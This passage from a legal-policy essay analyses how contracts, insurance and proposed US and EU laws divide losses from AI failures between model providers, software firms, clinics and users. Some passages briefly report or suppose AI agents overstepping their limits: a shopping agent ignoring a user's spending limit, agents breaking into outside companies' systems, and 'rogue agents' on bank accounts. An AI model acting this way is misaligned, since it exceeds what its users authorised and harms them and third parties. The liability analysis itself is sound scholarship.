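This rule protects sellers, but it doesn't determine whether the firm offering the agent should reimburse her. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. This approach works well for a company that replaces its own staff with software, since it would have been bound by what the staff did. It is less clear who "deploys" a consumer's shopping agent. The nurse chose the destination, but the firm built the agent, runs it and can correct it. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is developing such agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that customers don't want.

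Treating the purchase as the firm's act would give the firm a reason to make the agent respect spending limits. If one booking in a thousand goes wrong by €1,200, the firm could cover the losses by charging €1.20 per booking, whereas the nurse, if liable, would bear a large loss through bad luck. But if the firm were liable, she would have less reason to give clear instructions, and some customers would claim that the agent had misunderstood them when in fact they had changed their minds. The firm might respond by asking customers to approve every step, which would make the agent much less useful.

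The English taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The firm could hardly argue that overspending was unforeseeable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Agents have improved since, but this type of mistake is well known. However, the nurse's loss is purely financial, so in England she would usually have to rely on her contract with the firm, which may make her bear such losses.

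Under a shared rule, she would still be bound to the airline, but she and the firm would divide the €1,200 between them. Reed and colleagues suggest something similar for regulated businesses that use agents, such as banks. The business would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Applied to the flight, those factors might give the following results.

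| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who bears the €1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| She set a €200 limit and the agent ignored it | The firm | The firm |
| The app offered a spending limit, but she didn't set one | Both | Both |
| The agent showed her the price and she approved it without reading | She could | Mostly she |
| A fraudulent website tricked the agent into overpaying | The firm | The firm, which can pursue the fraudster |

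Liability in the third row depends on how often the app asks for approval. If it asks thirty times a day, she will probably stop reading the requests, much as clinicians come to accept rankings. The firm should then bear more of the loss, because it designed a check that people were unlikely to perform.

Sharing liability fits the facts best, but arguing about percentages could easily cost more than €1,200. A simple default would probably work better for small purchases, with the firm paying when the agent exceeds a recorded limit and the user paying when it stays within one. A business that lets an agent sign large contracts can afford a more detailed inquiry and can also require a second person to approve them.

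## How far can contracts move the loss to someone else?

M, S and C usually agree before any accident how much each can claim from the others. M sells to S and S sells to C, each on its own standard terms, and each supplier tries to leave most of the risk with its customer.

Suppliers can use several contract terms to shift losses to their customers. A warranty disclaimer states that the supplier doesn't promise the product will work. A liability cap limits how much the customer can recover, and a usage policy forbids certain uses. A supplier may also ask its customer to indemnify it against third parties' claims.

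### The terms of two model providers

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, Anthropic supplies the model and its answers "as is". If M used these terms, S would have to judge whether the answers suited triage and where a person should review them. Anthropic's liability can't exceed the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months", even for negligence or strict product liability. The terms also exclude consequential losses, which follow only indirectly from a breach. If an arbitrator classed S's payment to C as consequential, S might not recover even the capped amount.

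The OpenAI Services Agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap, but lifts it for wilful misconduct and gross negligence (roughly, extreme carelessness). A January 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks the document. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. It may update the services, but a customer can leave if an update makes them materially less capable. S could therefore leave if M replaced the model with a materially worse one, but M would not have promised to keep the old one running.

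OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add that its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment" of health conditions. They also require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its answers and exercise their own professional judgment. M could cite a clause like the first to argue that its model wasn't defective, but the argument would be less convincing if M also sold a version for hospitals.

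Liability caps are lower for consumers than for businesses. The table compares the business terms with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to consumers outside Europe.

| Terms | The most a customer can claim | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Claims related to inputs, or to uses that break certain rules |
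| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Claims related to the customer's application or content, or to uses that break the agreement |
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Claims related to almost any use |
| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | None, unless the customer is a business or organisation |

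Suppose the nurse had bought her travel agent on terms like these for $20 a month. After a year, she could claim at most $240 under OpenAI's cap and $120 under Anthropic's, well short of the €1,200 she lost on the flight. She might get nothing under OpenAI's service terms, which make users responsible for transactions an agent makes on their behalf. She probably wouldn't have known this, since consumers tend not to read long, confusing terms (Pandit, 2026).

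### Who indemnifies whom

The OpenAI agreement requires a customer to cover outsiders' claims related to the applications it builds, and the cap doesn't apply to this obligation. S's triage assistant would be such an application, so if the patient sued M, a literal reading of the clause would let M pass the entire €500,000 to S, even if M's model was at fault. An arbitrator might read the clause more narrowly.

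The business version of Anthropic's indemnity covers fewer claims, but it does cover those "related to" a user's inputs. The nurse's note is an input, so M could argue that the patient's claim is related to it. S would reply that the patient is complaining about the model's answer. Anthropic also can't use the indemnity to the extent that the allegation arises from its own breach of the agreement or violation of the law.

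In return, both companies promise to cover claims that their services or outputs infringe somebody's intellectual property, but neither promises to cover the patient's injury. The promises are uncapped but conditional. OpenAI's protection for outputs doesn't apply if the customer ignored relevant safety features, altered the output, or combined it with products from elsewhere. S always combines the model's output with its own software, so the promise protects S less than it protects a company whose staff use ChatGPT directly.

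In March 2025, TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology reported that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33 per cent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. These percentages count every vendor equally, so they don't show what share of customers have such terms.

Firms in S's position write similar clauses. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* lists several, though PromptArmor chose the examples and sells a service that monitors changes to such clauses. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, rejects liability for what an AI agent does, even if the action was foreseeable, and makes customers cover third parties' claims. Splunk, which sells data analysis software, appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features. In its terms for images and video,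 ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, rejects any liability related to outside providers. If S copied that clause, C would have no contractual claim against anyone when M's model failed, because C has no contract with M.

### The triage loss after two caps

Suppose the patient wins €500,000 from C. The contracts cap S's liability to C at €100,000 and M's liability to S at a year's fees, which are €40,000. If M's model was at fault and S is responsible to C for the whole assistant, C recovers €100,000 from S, and S recovers €40,000 from M. C then bears €400,000 of the loss, S €60,000 and M €40,000.

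The result depends only slightly on who could have prevented the accident. The next table assumes that C must compensate the patient no matter who was at fault, as a hospital may have to if it has a duty it can't delegate.

| Sole cause of the accident | C bears | S bears | M bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| C left one nurse to do the work of three | €500,000 | €0 | €0 |
| S's software cut off the sentence about jaw pain | €400,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
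| M's filter downgraded the ranking | €400,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |

The loss falls on the party that controlled its cause only in the first row. In the third, C pays ten times as much as M for a loss caused by a filter that only M can adjust. A blameless clinic pays just €100,000 less than one that caused the accident itself.

The caps also change who takes precautions. In the earlier figures, M's tests cost €2,200 a year and lowered the risk of an accident by 0.6 percentage points if C reviewed the rankings. With only €40,000 at stake, the tests would save M only €240 a year, so it skips them. The tests would be worth running for M only if its cap were at least about €367,000. C still does its reviews, because they cost €1,600 and save it €2,400. The total cost is €8,600 a year, compared with €7,800 if both firms took precautions.

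C may be able to get around M's cap, which doesn't ordinarily bind C because C never agreed to it. If national law lets C claim a contribution from M, and a court puts M's share at 20 per cent, C recovers €100,000 from M as well as the €100,000 from S. But if S gave M an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's agreement, M can then demand its €100,000 back from S. C would then bear €300,000, M nothing, and S €200,000, although S thought it had limited its exposure to €100,000.

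### If C is insolvent

If C has no money, the patient has to seek compensation from S and M, and neither cap limits how much he can claim. If a defect in M's model made the assistant defective, S and M would both be liable to him under the EU's product liability rules.

If he collects €500,000 from S and M's cap covers this kind of claim, S can pass on only €40,000 to M and bears the other €460,000. Anthropic's cap probably would cover it, since its wording includes strict product liability. If S has only €100,000, M bears the other €400,000, as in the earlier example, and an indemnity from S would be worthless. M's loss from the same accident therefore rises from €40,000 to €400,000 when its business partners can't pay.

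### When a bank customer's AI agent loses money

JPMorgan Chase uses its terms to deal with AI agents that others bring to its systems. Hong's *You don’t want rogue agents* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts because of the risk of "rogue agents". According to ActuIA, the bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. According to a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), Dimon said only that responsibility for misuse "could shift".

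JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website largely support what ActuIA reports. They make anyone who uses an AI agent "responsible for any actions or errors" that result when the agent misreads instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The clause covers agents that customers and other outsiders use, not agents the bank runs itself. The terms also preserve the bank's legal obligations to its clients, so the clause doesn't settle who pays when an agent empties a consumer's account.

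Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) explains that under US law, banks can be liable for unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, so they may have to cover AI agents' mistakes. CBA, a trade group for consumer banks, points to an exception under which a customer who gives her card or login details to "another person" may have to bear the cost of payments she didn't intend that person to make.

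An AI agent isn't legally a person, so a court would have to decide whether the exception applies. If it does, the customer would bear the loss even without JPMorgan's clause. If it doesn't, the clause can't release the bank from its duty to refund her. The clause probably matters more for business accounts, which these consumer rules don't protect.

A customer who dislikes the bank's terms may not be able to use her own AI agent on her account without the bank's permission. In March 2026, a US federal court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts. The users had given permission but Amazon hadn't, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The case is on appeal.

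Banks can also limit losses by restricting what AI assistants can do. Hong describes how the German firm Scalable Capital lets customers trade through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The assistants can't withdraw money or make payments, so they can't send a customer's savings to a stranger. Customers have to approve each trade, though they could still approve a bad one.

### Where the law overrides the contract

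The patient signed nothing with S or M, so their contracts don't reduce his claim, and the EU's product liability rules forbid S and M to exclude it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted by PYMNTS, writes that agreements between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice, as they sometimes do with franchisors.

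A person who uses a health app at home has accepted its terms, but consumer law can override them. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes limits on a supplier's liability for a consumer's death or injury. A $100 cap would therefore almost certainly fail if the app injured her. The cap is less certain to fail for a purely financial loss like the nurse's flight.

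OpenAI seems to have taken such differences into account, since its *Europe Terms of Use* are separate from its terms for the rest of the world. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI EU Terms of Use*, the European terms' addendum for business users caps liability at 12 months' fees or $100.

Businesses have less protection from unfair terms than consumers do, and how much varies by country. In Germany, standard terms can't exclude liability for carelessly injuring someone or for gross negligence, and courts largely apply these limits between businesses too. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. Other exclusions in standard terms generally have to be reasonable.

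That English ban protects the injured person rather than a company trying to recover what it paid them. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan* (1987), a careless excavator driver killed a man at a quarry. The driver's employer had hired out the excavator and driver under a contract that made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. The Court of Appeal upheld the clause because the man's widow had a valid claim against the employer regardless, and the clause affected only which company finally paid. A court would probably also reject an argument by C that S's cap was void because a patient had been injured, so C would have to show that the cap was unreasonable.

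Gross negligence is another common limit. New York courts, for example, won't enforce a clause that protects a company from the consequences of its own gross negligence. A court might refuse to enforce M's cap if M kept its filter running after dozens of clinics had reported missed heart attacks, but would probably enforce it if M merely overlooked a weakness that better tests would have found. C or S would need M's internal records to prove which happened.

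Even if C successfully challenges S's cap, M may not have to pay more. Suppose German law governs C's contract with S, and a court strikes out S's €100,000 cap. M's contract with S may be under different law. Anthropic's terms, for example, require European businesses to accept Irish law and arbitration in Dublin. If M's cap remains valid under its own contract, C recovers the full €500,000, S bears €460,000 and M still pays €40,000. The ruling protects C at the expense of S, which had no more say over M's terms than C had over S's.

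### When one side can't negotiate

Bargaining power varies a lot even among customers of the same supplier. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Goodwin expects large merchants to shift the risk of disputed purchases to the platforms that run AI shopping agents, and smaller merchants to have less leverage. A national hospital group might get S to raise its cap, while C has to accept the standard one.

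The written agreements that Article 25 of the AI Act will require do little to change this, because they concern the help S needs to comply with the Act, not who pays for an accident. M could meet the requirement with a standard document and keep its €40,000 cap, even for losses caused by its failure to send S the promised information. S will get better protection from a regulator's power to fine M for failing to cooperate.

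In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding an article to the AI Act on contracts for components of high-risk systems. Unfair terms that a company imposed on a small business or start-up in these contracts would not have been binding. The final Act left the article out.

Voluntary template terms from the AI Office would save S legal fees and show M what a reasonable request looks like, but M could refuse them. The EU also has model clauses, updated in 2025, for public bodies that buy AI. These cover matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, and leave liability to the rest of the contract. If a public hospital made them a condition of its tender, S might have to promise the hospital information that only M has.

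Better information can still prevent accidents, whatever the cap is. If M agrees to give a month's notice of updates, S can run its heart attack cases on the new model before any patient depends on it.

### Insurance and uninsured promises

Insurance could make a high liability cap affordable, but some policies exclude losses caused by AI. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes a 2024 accident at a German car factory, in which a robotic arm misjudged a component's position and injured a worker. The robot's maker, the AI vendor, the firm that installed the system, the factory and a parts supplier all denied liability. The insurer denied coverage because its policy excluded "autonomous decision-making errors". The worker's claim took 14 months to resolve.

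In the United States, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage as well as for claims such as defamation. If an insurer adds it to S's general liability policy, S could have no cover for an accident like the patient's unless another policy covers it.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. The policy would help S if M replaced a good model with a worse one, but it might not help if the model had been bad at recognising heart attacks from the start. Insurers that offer such cover need to measure how well a system works, and if they share the results, buyers may learn which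 models are more reliable.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the party giving it can pay. Suppose a large clinic persuades S to drop its liability cap and indemnify it in full. S has €100,000, and its insurance excludes AI claims. After the accident, S goes bankrupt and the clinic gets €100,000, the same amount it would have received under the cap.

S's insurance may not cover its promise to pay for claims against M, even if the policy has no AI exclusion, because many liability policies don't cover obligations that a company took on only by contract. M or C should therefore ask to see the policy before relying on an indemnity from S.

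### Are the caps justified?

Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it wouldn't offer its services on those terms without the limits on its liability. The same argument applies to M, which sells a cheap service to thousands of customers and doesn't know what most of them do with it. The €40,000 that S pays doesn't include a premium to cover heart attacks. S and C know much more about triage than M does and can buy insurance for it. If M had to cover every use, customers who only draft letters would pay for accidents in emergency rooms. On Coase's reasoning, a business that accepts a low liability cap in return for a low price may have made a good deal.

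Having thousands of customers makes the risk easier to spread. Suppose M has 10,000 business customers that each pay €40,000 a year. If one customer in 1,000 has an accident each year, and M owes €500,000 for each accident, M pays €5 million a year. That is €500 per customer, or 1.25 per cent of the fee.

M would find it harder to insure against one flaw that affects many customers at once. If a bad update caused an accident at each of 1,000 clinics, M would owe €500 million, more than its annual revenue. Insurers also avoid such losses because many claims arise at once and the total is so large. This is a good reason to set some overall limit on what M has to pay its customers, but not a good reason to limit each customer to a year's fees, because M could easily afford more than that for an isolated accident.

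M can also charge customers different prices. It could sell a medical licence with a higher price and a higher cap, which would give S a reason to reveal what it was building to get the cover. Customers who use the model to draft letters would pay nothing extra.

The providers' copyright indemnities show that they can accept uncapped liability towards thousands of customers. M might reply that copyright claims arise largely from its choice of training data, whereas injuries depend on what S and C do. That is a fair reason not to make M pay when S's software cuts off a note, but a much weaker one when M's training left the model bad at recognising heart attacks or when M's filter changed the ranking.

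A low price doesn't prove that S and C made a good deal. They can't see how carefully M tests, so they can't tell whether they are paying less for the same model or for a worse one. A higher liability cap for faults in the parts M controls would cost M little if those parts rarely failed, so M's willingness to offer one would give S some evidence of how reliable they are.

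## Which rules for dividing liability have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Under today's contracts, C can bear €400,000 of a loss that M's filter caused. Lawmakers, scholars and companies have proposed rules that would override or bypass such contracts. The US Congress and the European Parliament debated new rules in the autumn of 2026.

### Making the deployer pay

Schneier proposes that the law treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. C would then pay for the assistant's mistakes, much as it pays for the nurse's. This is simple for the patient, who knows the clinic and may never have heard of M. C also decides whether to use the assistant.

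Existing law on employers doesn't quite produce this result because the employee must first have committed a civil wrong, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. To produce it, a legislature would have to give AI agents legal duties of their own or make C strictly liable.

Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage organisations from using AI agents unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a register that links each agent to a legally responsible person, and they are promoting their own design for it. C could use the register to find out who is responsible for the assistant, but not how well it recognises heart attacks. M knows more than C about that, but in the earlier figures M stopped testing once C had to pay for everything.

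A US bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 would push liability in the same direction. It would shield AI developers from certain lawsuits if they publish their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability In Certain Uses* (2025). The bill covers tools that licensed professionals use for their clients, and the professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. This relies heavily on their catching errors. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and a nurse couldn't learn from a published specification that the software had cut a sentence from her note.

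### Making the developer pay

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill before the US Congress, takes the opposite approach. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would make a developer strictly liable for harm from an AI product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. People could also sue over careless design, missing warnings or broken promises. Harm includes purely financial loss, which the EU's product liability rules exclude, so the nurse could try to recover the €1,200 that her travel agent overspent.

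S is clearly a developer under the bill because it designed the assistant. M probably is too, because the bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a model. C is a deployer, and it would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss C as long as the developer was in the lawsuit and could pay. Leaving one nurse to do the work of three is neither modification nor intentional misuse, so the patient would need to rely on ordinary malpractice law to sue over the understaffing.

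If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, C takes its place and is liable to the same extent. The patient therefore still has somebody to sue if S goes bankrupt. But C might then pay €500,000 for a defect it had no way of finding, and its right to recover the money from S would be worth very little. The bill also refers to "the developer" as if there were only one, so it is unclear whether C would have to stand in for S while M was still solvent.

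The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer. M's €40,000 cap could be unenforceable, because S counts as a deployer of M's model as well as the developer of the assistant.

The bill is harder to apply to online models than to downloaded ones. If S downloads a model that is already bad at recognising heart attacks, the defect clearly existed when M distributed it. If M runs the model itself and replaces it overnight, M and the patient could disagree about whether the replacement was a new "sale or distribution".

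Model providers object that they can't foresee or control most uses. Google made this argument in its March 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, saying that developers often have little visibility into what deployers do with their models. The objection has some force when the deployer causes the error, as when S cuts off a note, but less when the model itself is defective.

The debate intensified after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was planning a narrower bill that would make AI firms pay for harm from reckless design and users pay for harm from reckless deployment. Other Republicans on the panel worried more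 about falling behind China.

The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation on hacking by AI agents. It would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never looked for the risk might escape liability under a recklessness standard. The legislation could help the patient only if an agent's attack had delayed his treatment, for instance by shutting down the emergency room's computers.

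Other drafts would impose broader duties. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI firms in a separate draft that would also override state AI laws. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

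Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December. In August, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed that bill as only introduced. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and are preparing legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto that legislation.

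### Making each firm pay for its own part

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides an AI system into layers of human decisions. In the triage example, M chose the model's training objective and data. S and C decided how to deploy it. The nurse wrote the note, and she and C had to respond if the assistant seemed to be failing. Hilbert would have courts ask three questions about each layer:

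1. Which decision was this party responsible for?
2. Did the decision cause a foreseeable kind of harm?
3. What share of the responsibility follows from those answers?

One of Hilbert's examples resembles S's shortened notes. A company builds a chatbot that forgets earlier messages, so it doesn't connect a violent request with later searches for a school map and gun shops. Hilbert would shift responsibility from the model's developer towards the company that designed the chatbot this way.

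Hilbert gives more responsibility to parties whose intentions were more specific. This seems right for deliberate misuse but could be too lenient towards M, whose intentions are almost always general. No one, including M, decided that the model should miss heart attacks. He also suggests that a clear warning can move responsibility downstream, which would give M a reason to write a long list of warnings instead of fixing the model.

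The App Association, which speaks for small software companies, wants responsibility to depend on what each party knows and how much it can reduce risk. (Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the association's funding.) This can lead to different results from Google's position, although the two sound similar. If M knew that its model missed heart attacks and S couldn't have found out, the association's principle would protect S.

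Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when an automated decision violates the state's discrimination laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that developers generally aren't liable if a deployer goes beyond the intended or documented use. The act also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor can't use an indemnity to pass that loss to an employer.

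Suppose a Colorado employer's software unlawfully rejects an older applicant, and a court awards her $100,000 and finds the software's developer 60 per cent at fault. The act doesn't create joint and several liability (Holland & Knight, 2026), so if the developer is bankrupt, she would probably get only the employer's $40,000. The act wouldn't help our patient, because it covers discrimination and largely exempts health care providers and medical devices.

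The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. LawFuel reported around mid-2026 that a court order barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the act until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order is directed at the attorney general, so it may not affect the fault rule in private lawsuits.

Other states have done less to divide losses. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developers and deployers from intentionally misusing AI in certain ways, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't set any party's share of liability.

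### Joint and several liability

Separate shares don't work well when nobody can separate the causes. For such cases, Hilbert suggests joint and several liability, modeled on the US law on cleaning up toxic waste sites. Under that law, a polluter can owe the entire cost unless it proves that its part of the harm is separable. If a court applied this to M and a firm that had fine-tuned its model, M could try to limit its share by showing that the original version ranked the same notes correctly. It makes sense for the companies to carry the burden of proof because they have the old versions and the test results.

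The European Parliament called for a rule of this kind in October 2020, in a proposal drafted by its member Axel Voss. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. C would have been a "frontend operator" because it controlled and benefited from the assistant's use. A "backend operator" was a firm that continuously defined the system's features and supplied data and essential support. This would probably have included S, and M if it ran the model. The patient could have claimed the full loss, up to €2 million, from any of them. The operators would then have divided the loss according to their degree of control.

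This protects the patient well, but it can be hard on a solvent firm that contributed little to the harm. M might therefore refuse to supply small firms, much as oil companies carried more of their own oil after Congress increased liability for spills.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive was milder. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if it refused. If a claimant established fault that was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the output. The defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

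Suppose C ignored S's instructions to monitor the rankings. The patient would have had to show that C broke this duty and that the wrong ranking injured him, but not exactly how the lack of monitoring led to the wrong ranking. However, the directive's recitals excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI system had only given advice. The nurse accepted the ranking, so the directive might not have helped this patient. It would have been more useful if the assistant had assigned patients to the waiting room automatically.

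The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Mozilla's *Civil Liability Along the AI Value Chain* summarises a report it commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila, who recommends a similar approach as a baseline. Firms along the chain would share responsibility where a claimant could show fault, and claimants would get better access to evidence and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. She would reserve stricter liability for some cases.

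The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

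The centre-right isn't completely united. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counts Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's argument doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages. A better argument against reviving the directive is that the new product liability rules already provide similar help with evidence and causation. Those rules don't apply to C's carelessness, to purely financial losses or to discrimination by itself. They also may not cover an agent that attacks somebody during testing, before its developer has put it on the market or into service. A new law could be limited to these cases.

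### Safe harbours for certified firms

A safe harbour protects a firm from some claims if it meets a set standard. The policy researcher Dean Ball proposed one in 2025. Private bodies, overseen by the government, would certify developers of the most advanced models. Certified developers would not be liable when customers misused those models. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have offered certified developers extra protection against injury claims, but it stalled in committee.

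Certification could tell S and C how reliable a model is, which they can't easily find out themselves. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, such information can improve care. But Shavell's point about standards that are too low also applies here, because M would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. Certifiers competing for M's business might also set lower requirements. If the certifier never tested the model on heart attacks without chest pain, the patient could lose his claim against M over the weakness that hurt him.

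### A fund paid for by the industry

Hilbert mentions two existing schemes that AI lawmakers could copy. In the United States, an excise tax on every vaccine dose funds a compensation programme, and nuclear operators must contribute to a shared insurance pool. About 60 per cent of the vaccine programme's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert sees such funds as a supplement to fault-based liability, not a replacement for it.

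A fund could pay the patient without making him prove who was careless, and S's bankruptcy wouldn't affect the payment. But the fund would still have to decide which injuries qualify. Nurses miss heart attacks too, so it might pay people whom a nurse working alone would also have sent to the waiting room.

A flat levy would also do little to prevent accidents. In the earlier figures, testing cost M €2,200 per clinic and lowered the expected loss by €4,000. If M supplies a tenth of all clinics and every supplier pays the same levy per clinic, M would get back only €400 of each €4,000 it saved the fund, so it wouldn't test. To encourage testing, the levy would have to rise with each firm's own accidents, as car insurance premiums do, and the fund would then have to investigate who caused them.

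### The rules applied to the patient

The table assumes that M's model was bad at recognising heart attacks and that S and C were careful. It treats each rule as the only source of compensation and leaves out private caps and indemnities.

| Rule | Whom can the patient sue? | Who finally bears the loss? | Who gains a reason to take care? | What if one firm can't pay? | What changes with downloaded weights? |
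|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | C | C | C | If C can't pay, the patient bears the rest | Nothing for the patient |
| Model provider pays | M | M | M | If M can't pay, the patient bears the rest, unless C must stand in | M pays for copies it can't correct |
| Each pays for its own part | M | M | Each firm, for what it controls | The patient loses that firm's share | M answers for flaws at release, S for its own changes |
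| Joint and several | S or M, if both are liable | S and M, by their shares | Both, and each has a reason to check the other's finances | The other pays | M may have to pay S's share without being able to monitor S |
| Safe harbour, with M certified | S, if the rule for uncertified firms makes it liable | S or the patient | M, up to the certified standard | The patient can't turn to M | The certificate may not cover a version S has changed |
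| Industry fund | Nobody; he claims from the fund | All firms that pay the levy, and their customers | Hardly anyone, if the levy is flat | The fund pays | It is hard to charge a levy on free copies |

Proposals often combine rules. The AI LEAD Act would make developers pay first, with the deployer as a backup. A fund could likewise pay only when the liable firm is bankrupt, which would protect the patient and still give solvent firms a reason to take care.

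### Which proposals would repeat the faults of labour and franchise law?

The European Parliament's 2020 proposal comes closest to joint employment, because it made firms liable for their continuing control and divided the loss according to how much control each had. M could be a backend operator if it ran the model, but probably not if it published the weights and stopped supporting them. M could therefore reduce its liability by giving up the ability to correct mistakes, as a franchisor can by staying out of its franchisees' affairs. Courts would also have to measure degrees of control, which has produced conflicting tests in labour law.

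Hilbert's layers are closer to the instrumentality test for franchisors, since both focus on the decision or activity that led to the harm. But M can't escape responsibility for a flaw in the model by staying uninvolved afterwards. The safety filter is a harder case, because M would again face less liability without one unless it were also liable for omitting reasonable precautions.

Colorado's act repeats two familiar problems. A company that sells a component for general use doesn't have a developer's duties if it has no actual knowledge that someone has built the component into a decision-making system, so it may prefer not to ask how buyers use it. The limit on liability for undocumented uses gives developers a reason to describe the intended use narrowly, much as Domino's disclaimed control over its franchisees' staff. The ban on certain indemnities at least prevents a developer from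 using its bargaining power to shift the cost of its own discrimination.

Making only the deployer pay would have the main drawback of a narrow joint-employer test, because the firm closest to the patient would bear the loss even if a richer firm could have prevented it. The AI LEAD Act's backup rule reverses vicarious liability by making the deployer pay for a developer it can't supervise. The deployer can choose a well-insured developer but can't make it test its model.

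Strict liability for defective models, as under the EU's product liability rules, gives M less reason to avoid supervising S. A flat levy removes that reason, but it also removes most of M's reason to test.
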